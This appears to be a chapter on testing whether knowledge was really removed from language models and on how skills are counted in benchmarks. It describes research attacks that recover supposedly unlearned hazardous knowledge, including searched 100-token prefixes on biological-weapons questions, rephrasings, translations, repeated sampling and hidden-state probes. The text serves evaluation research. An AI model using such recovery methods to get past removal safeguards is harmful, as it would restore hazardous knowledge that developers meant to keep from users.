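A developer who has removed the Space Needle's location from a model still has to test whether it is gone, and the result can depend as much on the test as on the model. In the Challenger experiment, one removal looked almost complete when tested with direct questions but failed when tested with reversed ones. The answer format, the reference answer, the language and the part of the model tested can change the verdict just as much.

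### Letters, free text and paired questions

A tester can score a four-option question by letter or by text. Let *q* be the question alone, *p* the question with its lettered options, and *a*₁ to *a*₄ the texts of the options. The model's choice is then one of

$$\arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(\ell \mid p) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \arg\max_{i}\; \frac{1}{|a_i|}\log P(a_i \mid q)$$

where |*a*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in the option. A third possibility is to let the model write freely and check what it wrote.

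Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compared such scores on WMDP-Bio, the questions about biological weapons. They put a 100-token string, found by automated search, in front of each question to bring back the removed knowledge. An unlearned model then scored 53.9% when it answered by letter, close to the original model's accuracy, but only 26.3% when it wrote its answers.

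The format also changed which method looked better. Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest text that would make a model give the right answer, and counted a question as recovered if that text was short enough. When the right letter only had to rank above the other three, RMU and NPO both did slightly better than no unlearning. When it had to rank above every other token in the vocabulary, both did much better. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU still reduced recovery in biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to increase it.

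In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) kept the formats the same and varied the questions. Their target unit is a claim from a scientific paper, such as that training a multilingual model on English job titles improves its ranking of skills in English but worsens it in other languages. Such a claim doesn't fit into one triple. They wrote up to eight questions about each claim, in four formats, and divided them into two sets. A method that removes the claim should lower accuracy on both sets, even if it trains on only one.

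| Model, papers and method | Trained on | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, computer science, gradient ascent with a retain set | First set | 94.2% → 58.2% | 89.2% → 88.2% |
| OLMo, computer science, gradient ascent with a retain set | Second set | 94.2% → 78.4% | 89.2% → 83.6% |
| Llama 3, medicine, NPO with a retain set | First set | 71.9% → 26.7% | 56.5% → 15.4% |

In the first row, a developer would report substantial removal after testing the training questions but almost none after testing the other set. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress answers to the questions they train on. The other two rows don't fit this conclusion well. Training on the second set lowered accuracy more on the first set than on the second, and the Llama model lost accuracy on both. Llama's score on a general knowledge test also fell 17 points, although its accuracy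 on other questions about the same papers rose.

Accuracy fell most on true-or-false questions and on questions about whether a reason explains an assertion. A high error rate on true-or-false questions is weak evidence of removal, because each has only one wrong answer. If a model reliably labels true statements about a claim "false", anyone who notices can recover the claim by reversing the labels.

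### The answer used for scoring

Some tests don't look at what a model writes. They measure how probable it finds an answer that the tester has chosen. TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, compares a paraphrase *ã* of the right answer with a set *W* of wrong answers:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} P(w \mid q)^{1/|w|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

A low ratio means the model favours the right answer. The tester computes *R* for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with a model retrained without the forgotten authors. A statistical test then gives *p*, the probability of a difference at least this large between the two sets of ratios if both came from the same distribution. Forget quality is the base-10 logarithm of *p*, and its best possible value is 0.

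In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the authors from a Llama 3.1 model. Forget quality, measured with paraphrased answers, rose from −20.73 to −5.03, an apparent improvement. When they instead used the original answers, which the method had trained on, the same unlearned model scored −31.05. It could still state word for word that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

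Here the removal scored better against paraphrases than against the exact training answer, although the usual concern is that a method suppresses the exact answer and leaves paraphrases intact. Neither reference is therefore always the stricter one. A tester who had read a few of the model's answers would have noticed the failure without any reference answer.

### The language of the question

A request to remove a fact rarely specifies a language, but the training questions are always in a particular language. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, tested removal with translations of TOFU. Their method, UNLEARN, finds the part of the weights that encodes the forget set, separates that part from what related tasks need, and subtracts it. A model passes if *p* is above 0.1, which is equivalent to a forget quality above −1, so the gradient ascent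 model above fails with either reference answer. The table gives *p* for Llama 3.

| Language of the test | After removal in English | After removal in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 (pass) | 0.002 (fail) |
| Spanish | 0.197 (pass) | 0.00004 (fail) |
| Italian | 0.249 (pass) | 0.0000009 (fail) |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.174 (pass) | 0.090 (fail) |
| Hindi in its own script | 0.040 (fail) | 0.154 (pass) |

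The removal would have passed a test in English but failed one in Hindi script. Poor translation is unlikely to explain the difference, because bilingual reviewers accepted 96.5% of a sample of the Hindi translations. Lizzo and Heck also found that the languages share part of the weights involved. Removing the shared part caused forgetting in every language, while removing a part specific to one language mainly affected that language.

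The pass mark exaggerates some of these differences. Before removal, *p* was below one in ten billion in every language, so a rise to 0.040 is a large change even though it still fails. *p* also depends on the number of questions. With fewer, the same difference between two models is harder to detect, and a weak removal can pass. Lizzo and Heck tested only one method across languages, on invented facts that the models had learned in a short period of extra training.

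An access path is one way of reaching a given piece of information, such as a translation, a rewording, a picture or a deliberate attack. If a removal passes a test that uses one path, the result is evidence about that path only.

### Average and worst case

A tester who uses several rewordings has to combine the results. Average-case scoring reports the share of all answers that are correct. Worst-case scoring counts a fact as still present if any answer is correct. If a model answers each of *n* rewordings correctly with independent probability *r*, the average is *r*, but the probability of at least one correct answer is

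$$1-(1-r)^n$$

With *r* = 0.1 and ten rewordings, the average is 10% and the worst-case score is about 65%. Both are correct. The average estimates how often a user who asks once will get the fact, and the worst-case score estimates how often a user who tries all ten wordings will get it at least once.

A real model's answers to rewordings of the same fact aren't independent, and the gap between the average and worst-case scores shows how the remaining knowledge is distributed. Suppose a model correctly answers every rewording about one fact in ten and none about the other nine. Both scores are then 10%, because the developer has removed nine facts in ten and missed the other. If the average is 10% but the worst-case score is 65%, the developer has weakened most facts without removing them.

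In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), Singh, Müller and colleagues applied worst-case scoring to existing methods. For each of 100 questions about five historical events, three language models wrote 15 rewordings. The tested model answered each rewording alone and again after three unrelated questions with their answers, which encourage it to answer. A fact counted as forgotten only if a second model found no correct answer in any response. After unlearning, measured accuracy on the facts meant to be forgotten was up to 43 points higher under this test than when each question was asked once. On RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, using nine rewordings raised measured accuracy by 6 to 28 points, depending on the method.

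The original models' scores also rose, by 31 points on the historical facts and 17 on RWKU. Much of the increase therefore comes from giving any model more chances, and a worst-case score after unlearning is only meaningful when compared with the worst-case score before it. On the historical facts, the original model scored 76%. SimNPO and DPO each reduced this to 32%, RMU to 12% and NPO to 6%. JensUn, the researchers' own method, trains the model to answer "No idea" and reached 0%. Some removals therefore still look successful under worst-case scoring. However, some methods with low scores made the model's other answers worse. Gradient ascent with a retain set reached 2%, but on ordinary requests a judge usually preferred the original model's answers.

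The same arithmetic applies to asking one question repeatedly. Many tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, while chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore score the most revealing of *k* sampled answers. If a tester draws *n* samples and *c* of them contain the fact, the estimated probability that a user who draws *k* will see it is

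$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If two samples out of 200 name Seattle, the leak rate, meaning the chance that at least one answer drawn from those samples names Seattle, is 1% for one answer but about 54% for 64. Sampling can reveal a fact that greedy decoding misses, because one unlikely token at the start can make the rest of the answer very probable. In experiments, leakage rose sharply with *k*, the number of answers sampled, for almost all existing methods.

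### What remains inside the model

All these tests examine what a model writes or how probable it finds an answer. A model can also pass them while the fact remains in its activations. The last step of the computation multiplies a hidden vector *R* by a matrix *W* and adds a vector *b*, which gives one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change its result. Suppose moving *R* in some direction *v* changes every score equally, so that *Wv* = λ**1**, where **1** is a list of ones. Then for any distance α,

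$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W(R+\alpha v)+b\big) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(WR+b+\alpha\lambda\mathbf{1}\big) = \mathrm{softmax}(WR+b)$$

A model could represent "Seattle" along *v* without this affecting its output. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues prove a more general version of this in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning and How to Fix it* (2026). The proof shows that this is possible, but experiments have to establish whether it happens.

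The researchers trained a separate decoder on each layer of unlearned models, using part of the forget set, and tested it on the rest. One question was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After NPO, the model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports a compatible pattern, in which unlearning hardly changed the representations in the first two-thirds of the layers and most of the change came near the output.

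Researchers can retrain an image classifier without the forgotten data and use it as a comparison, which would take too much computation for a large language model. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, removed one class of pictures, then trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) on the model's last-layer features. The table shows accuracy on the removed class for two picture collections, one with 10 classes and one with 100.

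| Model | Output, 10 classes | Probe, 10 classes | Output, 100 classes | Probe, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 77.4% | 0% | 85.2% |
| Unlearned with random labels | 0% | 92.5% | 0% | 79.0% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% | 0.2% | 72.4% |

Every removal succeeded when judged by the model's output and failed when judged by probe accuracy alone. The retrained model, which had never seen the class, also failed the probe test. Features learned from cats and horses are evidently good enough to distinguish dogs once a probe is trained on labelled examples of them. Compared with the retrained model, random labels left too much behind in the first collection, but SCRUB did not. In the second collection, all seven unlearned models scored below the retrained one, so these probe results give no evidence that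 anything remained.

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) used ten classifiers retrained without the removed class as their reference, instead of one, because training runs differ by chance. They measured how similar models' representations of that class were, from 0 to 1. A held-out retrained model scored 0.80 against the ten, the original model scored 0.58, and a model treated with the unlearning method SCRUB scored 0.52, although its output accuracy on the class was 0%. SCRUB had therefore moved the representations away from the original without bringing them closer to those of a model that never saw the class. Yong and colleagues call their comparison a diagnostic and say that a model within the normal range may still not have forgotten.

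### When the test supplies the answer

The retrained classifiers show that a test can make a successful removal look like a failure. A probe trained on the removed material may learn that material from its training data, even if the model no longer has it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) avoids this in an artificial language by training the probe only on grammar rules the model should keep, then testing it on the deleted ones. The probe can succeed only if the model still represents the deleted rules in the same way as the others.

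A prompt can also supply information. Feng and colleagues estimate that 55% accuracy on WMDP-Bio's roughly 1,300 questions takes about 1,430 bits, at 2 bits per correct answer. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits. Fewer bits would be enough, since guessing already gets a quarter of the answers right. This shows only that the string could hold the answers.

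In their experiment, they trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used it to search for a string that brings out the answers. Putting this string in front of questions raised the accuracy of the ordinary version of the model from 39.9% to 53.8%. That version had undergone no unlearning, so the gain wasn't recovery of removed knowledge. The string may have added information or only helped the model use what it already had. Either way, a tester who saw the same gain after unlearning could easily mistake it for evidence that the removal had failed. Attempts to recover knowledge by further training raise a similar doubt, because the training can teach a model things it never knew.

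Guessing also produces false failures, especially with worst-case scoring. A model that guesses independently on ten rewordings of a yes-or-no question is right at least once 99.9% of the time. TOFU contains many yes-or-no questions, which is one reason Singh and colleagues chose facts whose answers are names, dates and places.

Even an open question can have a guessable answer. *Leak@k* includes a question about the new number of bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The answer is 669. Three unlearned models wrote irrelevant text under greedy decoding but gave 669 in the most revealing of 64 samples. So did a model retrained without the article. The retrained model may have guessed a number close to 666, and the unlearned models may have done the same.

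### Matching a retrained model or denying users the answer

Some researchers judge a removal by whether the model behaves like one retrained without the data. In their survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), Lizzo and Heck explain that this was the field's original goal, when the main motives were privacy law and requests to delete particular records. This test has the advantage of accounting for what a model could guess or infer without the data.

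Cho and colleagues show what the standard can detect. They asked for the profession of an invented author's father. Retrained models guessed plausible jobs, such as videographer or dermatologist, and models from different training runs favoured similar guesses. After unlearning, one model repeated the word "narratives", another wrote gibberish, and a third sometimes said that its understanding didn't cover the subject. To measure this, Cho and colleagues sample answers from both models and add the divergence in each direction:

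$$D(P_{\text{retrained}}\,\|\,P_{\text{unlearned}}) + D(P_{\text{unlearned}}\,\|\,P_{\text{retrained}})$$

None of the five methods tested came close to the small difference between two retrained models. Strange answers to questions about one person can also reveal that a developer removed information about that person.

Other researchers judge a removal by what a user can still obtain. Singh and colleagues argue that privacy law requires the information to be unrecoverable, so a removal fails if even one reworded question recovers it. They count "No idea" as a success, although a model retrained without the information would probably guess. "No idea" is surely the better answer when the question is about a real person, since a fluent guess about someone's father could be false and harmful. The retrained model may also still infer the fact, so it isn't always safe either, and retraining for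 every request would cost too much.

The right standard, like the right removal method, depends on the reason for the request. If someone objects to the use of their data, the right comparison is a model retrained without it. If the aim is to keep an address secret or remove hazardous knowledge, worst-case scoring is suitable, along with tests of the activations if outsiders can download the weights. But testers still need to know how a model without the knowledge would score, or they can't tell a leak from a guess. When retraining is impossible, a rough substitute is to ask about something that doesn't exist. If 1% of a model's answers place an invented tower in Seattle, placing the Space Needle there at the same rate is little evidence of a leak.

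### What a claim of removal should state

Feng and colleagues recommend publishing a table of leakage in each format, with a limit on how much information the test may add. Lizzo and Heck want every claim to list the access paths behind it. Together with the other results, this suggests that a claim of removal should give:

- the target unit and the examples used for training
- the formats, languages, rewordings and number of samples in the test, and whether any of them appeared in training
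- the reference answer or judge, and both the average and worst-case scores
- the same scores for the original model, and for a retrained model or another estimate of guessing
- any examples, prompts or labels that the test itself supplied
- the access paths that nobody tested.

A hypothetical claim about removing the Space Needle's location might read as follows. The developer trained the model on 20 English questions to remove the location. The test used ten new English rewordings, with 64 free-text answers sampled for each. Before removal, all 640 answers named Seattle. After removal, six did, spread over four rewordings, as did four of 640 answers to matching questions about a made-up tower. The developer did not test other languages, questions that start from Seattle, or the model's activations.

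## Counting skills and capabilities

Developers also test for abilities, such as solving geometry problems or breaking into computers, and sometimes try to remove them. Skills have no equivalent of the triple to mark where one ends and the next begins, and they may not come in separate units.

### Skills as indivisible chunks

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that skills come in discrete units. They wanted to explain why a model's average loss (its error in predicting the next token) falls smoothly as the model gets larger, while particular abilities can appear suddenly at a certain size.

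They propose that models learn "quanta", indivisible modules that each retrieve a fact, carry out an algorithm or provide some other basic skill. Recalling the Space Needle's city could be one quantum, and adding two numbers another. The theory makes three assumptions:

- A model has either learned a quantum or not, and its performance depends only on which quanta it has learned.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first.
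- The frequencies with which predictions need the quanta follow a power law.

If *p*ₖ is the share of predictions that need the *k*-th quantum, the power law is

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

The number α sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each prediction needs exactly one quantum, and that learning it cuts the loss on those predictions from *b* to *a*. A model with the first *n* quanta then has an average loss of

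$$L_n = \sum_{k \le n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k > n} b\,p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

With α = 1, *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, 61% of predictions depend on the first quantum, 15% on the second and 0.6% on the tenth. The loss is 0.058 after ten quanta and 0.030 after 20, so doubling the number of quanta roughly halves it. If the Space Needle's city is the 1,000th quantum, only one prediction in 1.6 million depends on it. Learning it removes all the loss on those predictions but only about 0.1% of the remaining average loss, so the average loss over a long series of such jumps looks like a smooth curve.

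Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, which is cruder than counting bits per parameter. The number of quanta learned is then proportional to the number of parameters *N*, and the loss above *a* falls as *N*^(−α). They also assume that a model needs at least τ examples to learn a quantum. Among *D* examples, about *Dp*ₖ involve quantum *k*, so the last quantum learned satisfies *Dp*ₙ = τ. This makes *n* proportional to *D*^(1/(α+1)), and the loss above *a* falls as *D*^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 1, halving the loss above *a* takes twice the parameters if model size is the limit, or four times the data if data is.

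They tested the theory by training small networks on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each task was to work out whether three particular bits in a string of 100 added up to an odd or even number. The networks learned each task abruptly, roughly in order from the most common to the rarest, while the average loss fell smoothly.

### Doubts about natural language

Those tasks were separate by design. In the Pythia family of language models, Michaud and colleagues found that loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They call the latter tokens polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes. If the theory is right, predicting most tokens draws on many quanta. They concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and that the sudden drops could be noise, because they had only one training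 run per size. They thought their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

They also looked for quanta in the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 predictions that the model got right and grouped those with similar gradients, assuming that similar gradients indicate a shared mechanism. Some groups looked like skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 predicted from the loss curve, and the researchers estimated an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This supports the prediction only weakly, since the same method gave about −1.1 on the artificial tasks, where the true exponent was −1.4. The researchers also had to choose the number of groups in advance, so the method can't determine how many skills the model has.

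### Skills that wait for each other or share parts

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, agree that skills are discrete but explain differently when a model learns them. Three of them had also worked on the quantization model, in which a network learns all its skills in parallel and a skill ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn. When the team trained a network on two tasks, one ten times rarer than the other, the rarer task took only about twice as long. The network began to improve quickly on it just after finishing learning the common one.

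They trace this to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Some optimisers use mainly the direction of each adjustment and ignore its size. The most common unlearned skill then determines nearly every adjustment until the network has learned it, and the next most common skill does the same. In the strictest version of this account, every skill takes equally long to learn, so the time from the start of training until the network learns the tenth skill would be ten times as long as for the first. In the quantization model with α = 1, it would be 100 times as long.

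The domino account also predicts equal scaling exponents for model size and training time, while the quantization model predicts a smaller one for time. Published estimates for one family of models are 0.34 for size and 0.28 for time, but a later reanalysis raised the time exponent to 0.37, which is closer to the domino account's prediction. On the artificial tasks, the best-performing optimiser settings gave results between the two predictions. Liu and colleagues don't claim that their account fully describes real models.

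Both accounts treat skills as independent, at least in their simplest form. In September 2026, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, dropped this assumption. Their quanta are reusable computations that can build on one another. A network that has to compute *x*⁸ may find it easier to learn squaring first and apply it three times. If *p* is the share of examples that need a computation, and κ is the difficulty of learning it given what the network already has, its priority is

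$$\omega = \frac{p}{\kappa}$$

One experiment used "child" tasks that a network could solve by reusing the solution to a "parent" task. The network learned the parent tasks first when the child tasks were only slightly more common, but when the child tasks were five times as common, it learned most of them first, apparently by a direct route. Two models could therefore pass the same tests with different sets of underlying skills, depending on how often each task came up in training.

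Minniti and colleagues also trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, to turn numerals into English words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". They extracted 13 candidate units from its training history. A simplified model built from these units chose the same next word as the original 84.7% of the time. But the count of 13 depended on their rule for when to stop looking for more units. A finer analysis used 22 units, and a program they wrote by hand for the same task had 20. They haven't tested the method on natural language or large models, and don't yet know whether separate training runs would yield the same units.

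### How evaluators divide skills

Evaluators can't wait for this to be settled, so they divide skills in other ways. The simplest is to treat each benchmark as one skill, named after the benchmark. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) examined three benchmarks, BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, and found that their creators had defined the intended capabilities poorly and offered little evidence that the questions measured them. It recommends that benchmark designers, like designers of educational tests, justify their choice of capability, the pool of questions, how the questions are presented to test-takers, which questions are used and how the answers are scored.

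A single score can also hide large differences. GPT-4o mini answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements correctly on the mathematics benchmark MATH, but only 49.1% of those about geometry with trigonometry. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, found this by sorting the questions into a tree:

1. A language model describes the capability that each question needs, without mentioning the question's details.
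2. A second program turns each description into a vector, so that similar descriptions are close together.
3. A clustering program splits the questions into groups, choosing the number of groups that separates them best, and keeps splitting until each question stands alone.
4. A language model names each group by summarising the groups below it.

To find weaknesses, the program looks for branches where the model scores significantly below a chosen threshold, both overall and in every sizeable sub-branch. This avoids reporting a weakness in algebra as a whole when the model is weak only in abstract algebra. Training data aimed at the weaknesses improved a model's MATH score 2.5 times as much as data aimed at mathematics in general. But the program groups questions by how a language model describes them, so two questions in the same branch may depend on different mechanisms in the model being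 tested.

Experts can instead fix the list in advance. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 domains and 91 subskills, drawn mainly from research on human cognition. Perception, attention and memory form the bottom layer, with abilities such as reasoning above them and others such as planning and moral reasoning at the top. The researchers separated understanding what words mean from understanding what a speaker implies, because a model could be good at one and bad at the other. When they sorted 15,934 papers on language models into the domains, 21.3% directly studied reasoning, while six domains each appeared in fewer than 2%. A common list makes such gaps visible, but the domains can overlap, and the researchers haven't validated the proposed dependencies between them.

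The last approach works backwards from the scores of many models. If models that do well on one task also do well on another, a single underlying factor may explain both. For task *i* and model *j*, the usual equation is

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_f L_{if}\,F_{fj} + E_{ij}$$

where *F* is the model's strength on factor *f*, *L* is how much the task depends on that factor, and *E* is error. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied this to 19 tasks from a public leaderboard. One factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns suspected that it mostly reflected model size, and built a version in which size influences the factors. This version also rescaled the scores, because they level off near the top and bottom of each test. It produced two large factors, which explained 41% and 36%.

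However, the difference seems to come from the rescaling, because a version with the new scale but without model size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. Whether these tasks measure one main ability or two can therefore depend on the scale an evaluator uses. Kearns's version also predicted scores on unseen tasks slightly better than an existing method, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

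The table applies each approach to two abilities: naming the city where a landmark such as the Space Needle is located and working out the local time there.

| Approach | Two skills if | Naming the city and working out the time |
|---|---|---|
| Quanta | a model learns them as separate modules | Probably two or more, since a model can have the city without the time zone |
| One benchmark, one skill | each has its own benchmark | One, if a single geography test includes both |
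| Capability tree | their descriptions fall into different branches | One near the top of the tree, perhaps two further down |
| Fixed taxonomy | the experts list them separately | Two, if the evaluator assigns one to memory and the other to reasoning |
| Factors | different models are good at each | One, if the same models are best at both |

Factors are a poor guide for someone who wants to remove a skill. If every developer trains models on both mathematics and programming, scores on the two will rise together and may look like one factor, even if a developer could remove either one without the other.

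### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Even a well-chosen division of skills fails if the questions measure something else. Zeng and colleagues found an example in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. In a branch labelled as inclusive and ethical communication, GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over ones that refused, so a high rank reflected something close to the opposite of the labelled ability.

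Psychologists call the match between a test and the ability it is named after construct validity. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of what it requires:

- On the causal account, the ability must really exist in the test-taker and cause the score. This is hard to show for a language model. Researchers have found internal mechanisms for narrow operations such as addition, but not for reasoning in general.
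- On the inferential account, an evaluator must justify the conclusions drawn from a score. Freiesleben objects that this gives little help in deciding what "reasoning" means in the first place.
- On the nomological account, which Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955, an ability is defined by its place in a network of related abilities and tests.

Freiesleben favours the third. To test reasoning, an evaluator would first write down how it should relate to other abilities, starting from theories of human intelligence. They would then build tests of narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence or judging a syllogism, and check that independent tests of the same task agree. Finally, they would combine the results into a reasoning score and check whether it relates to other abilities as predicted. For instance, it should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.

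If the results don't fit, either the tests or the nomological network could be wrong. Quine described the same difficulty for beliefs in general. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature. Changing the network would change what "reasoning" means, so two evaluators with different networks would be measuring different things under one name. Critics of the nomological account say that correlations alone can't show that an ability exists. Freiesleben replies that correlations still give partial support for using the word for that ability.

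In Kearns's data, the average correlation between the 19 tasks was 0.64, and still 0.48 after adjusting for model size. A new test would therefore probably correlate with established reasoning tests whatever it measured. Finding abilities that a reasoning score should *not* track is a harder and more informative test.

A human-based network must also account for uneven human abilities. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed one word in everyday problems about cause and effect, which changed the right answer. Both people and language models could succeed on one version and fail on another that seemed to need the same understanding. If such failures show that a model has no general skill of causal reasoning, they are also evidence that people lack one.

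### Knowing the facts and reasoning with them

A wrong answer to a science question can mean that the model lacks a fact or that it can't reason with the facts it has. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the two by supplying the facts. They extracted general statements of fact from the written reasoning of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, and put them in a weaker model's prompt. In a manual check of 300 samples, none of the statements gave away part of the answer.

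The table shows scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and for versions of it trained further on worked solutions in mathematics, science or both.

| Model | No added facts | With facts from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 35.3% | 47.2% |
| Trained on mathematics | 39.5% | 53.5% |
| Trained on science | 41.6% | 52.5% |
| Trained on both | 40.8% | 54.5% |

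Supplying facts helped the original model more than any of the extra training did. The trained versions still did better than the original when both had the same facts, so reasoning mattered as well.

The mathematics training hardly changed which facts the model could recall. When asked directly about facts that the mathematics-trained version had used on GPQA, the original got 72.3% right and the trained version 73.0%. On MMLU-Pro, however, facts taken from the trained version's reasoning raised the original's score to 63.7%, compared with 59.0% for facts from its own reasoning. The training seems to have made the model better at bringing up the right facts when it needs them.

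DeepSeek-R1 had already worked on the question, so its list supplied facts and indicated which ones were relevant. Choosing relevant facts is arguably part of reasoning, so the boundary between knowledge and reasoning is less clear than the experiment's design suggests. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the list may make a problem easier even for a model that already knows everything on it.

### One right answer or several

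As with single facts, a capability score depends on how many correct answers a model must give to earn a point. *EarthRecord* (2026) reports how often 12 models correctly answered each of 226 questions about satellite images in three attempts. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

| Model | Right all three times | Average of single attempts | Right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
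| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85% | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 40% | 63% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 19% | 31% | 43% |

The rule hardly matters for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Luna is clearly better than Qwen 3.7 Flash on single attempts, but Luna is right all three times on 42 questions and Qwen on 44. A first run can also hide differences in consistency. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the first-run scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol on 25 solvable problems had overlapping margins of error. Over three runs, Astra solved all 25 every time, while Sol solved only 16 every time.

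In *EarthRecord*, requiring three right answers out of three lowered the six leading models' scores by 6.8 points on mapping questions, but by only 2.4 on questions computed from recorded variables. Some drop is inevitable when every attempt has to succeed, but the models were less consistent on mapping questions. A developer who saw only the overall score would miss this difference.

### Removing documents without removing the skill

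Suppose a developer removes material about cyberattacks from a model's training data to limit misuse, and the model scores 80% on a hacking test. The same model trained on all the data scores 90%, and the developer's previous model scores 30%. Removing the material lowers the score by 10 points, a sixth of the 60-point gain the model would otherwise have made over the previous one.

Data filtering, unlike domain unlearning, aims to keep the model from ever learning the skill, yet most of the skill is still there, possibly because the filter missed some documents. In the quantization model, a language model learns a skill if the training data contain at least a minimum number of examples of it. Suppose the minimum is 1,000, and the training data contain 50,000 examples of a hacking technique. A filter that catches 95% of them leaves 2,500, so the model still learns the technique. The same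 filter would leave only 75 of the 1,500 documents that contain a particular fact, too few for the model to learn it.

Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because hacking draws on skills that the model needs for other work. A hacker has to read unfamiliar code, notice mistakes in it, write short programs and understand how computers communicate. Ordinary programming documents teach all of these skills. In Minniti and colleagues' terms, many other examples create demand for these computations, and once a model has them, it can more easily learn to combine them for an attack. Removing these skills too would make the model worse at programming.

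A tester can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right or what the model lost. The tester could borrow Li and colleagues' method by putting facts from the removed documents in the prompt and repeating the hacking test. If the score returned to about 90%, the model would mainly have lost facts, and anyone with the documents could supply them again. If it stayed near 80%, the documents had probably also taught the model how to use those facts.
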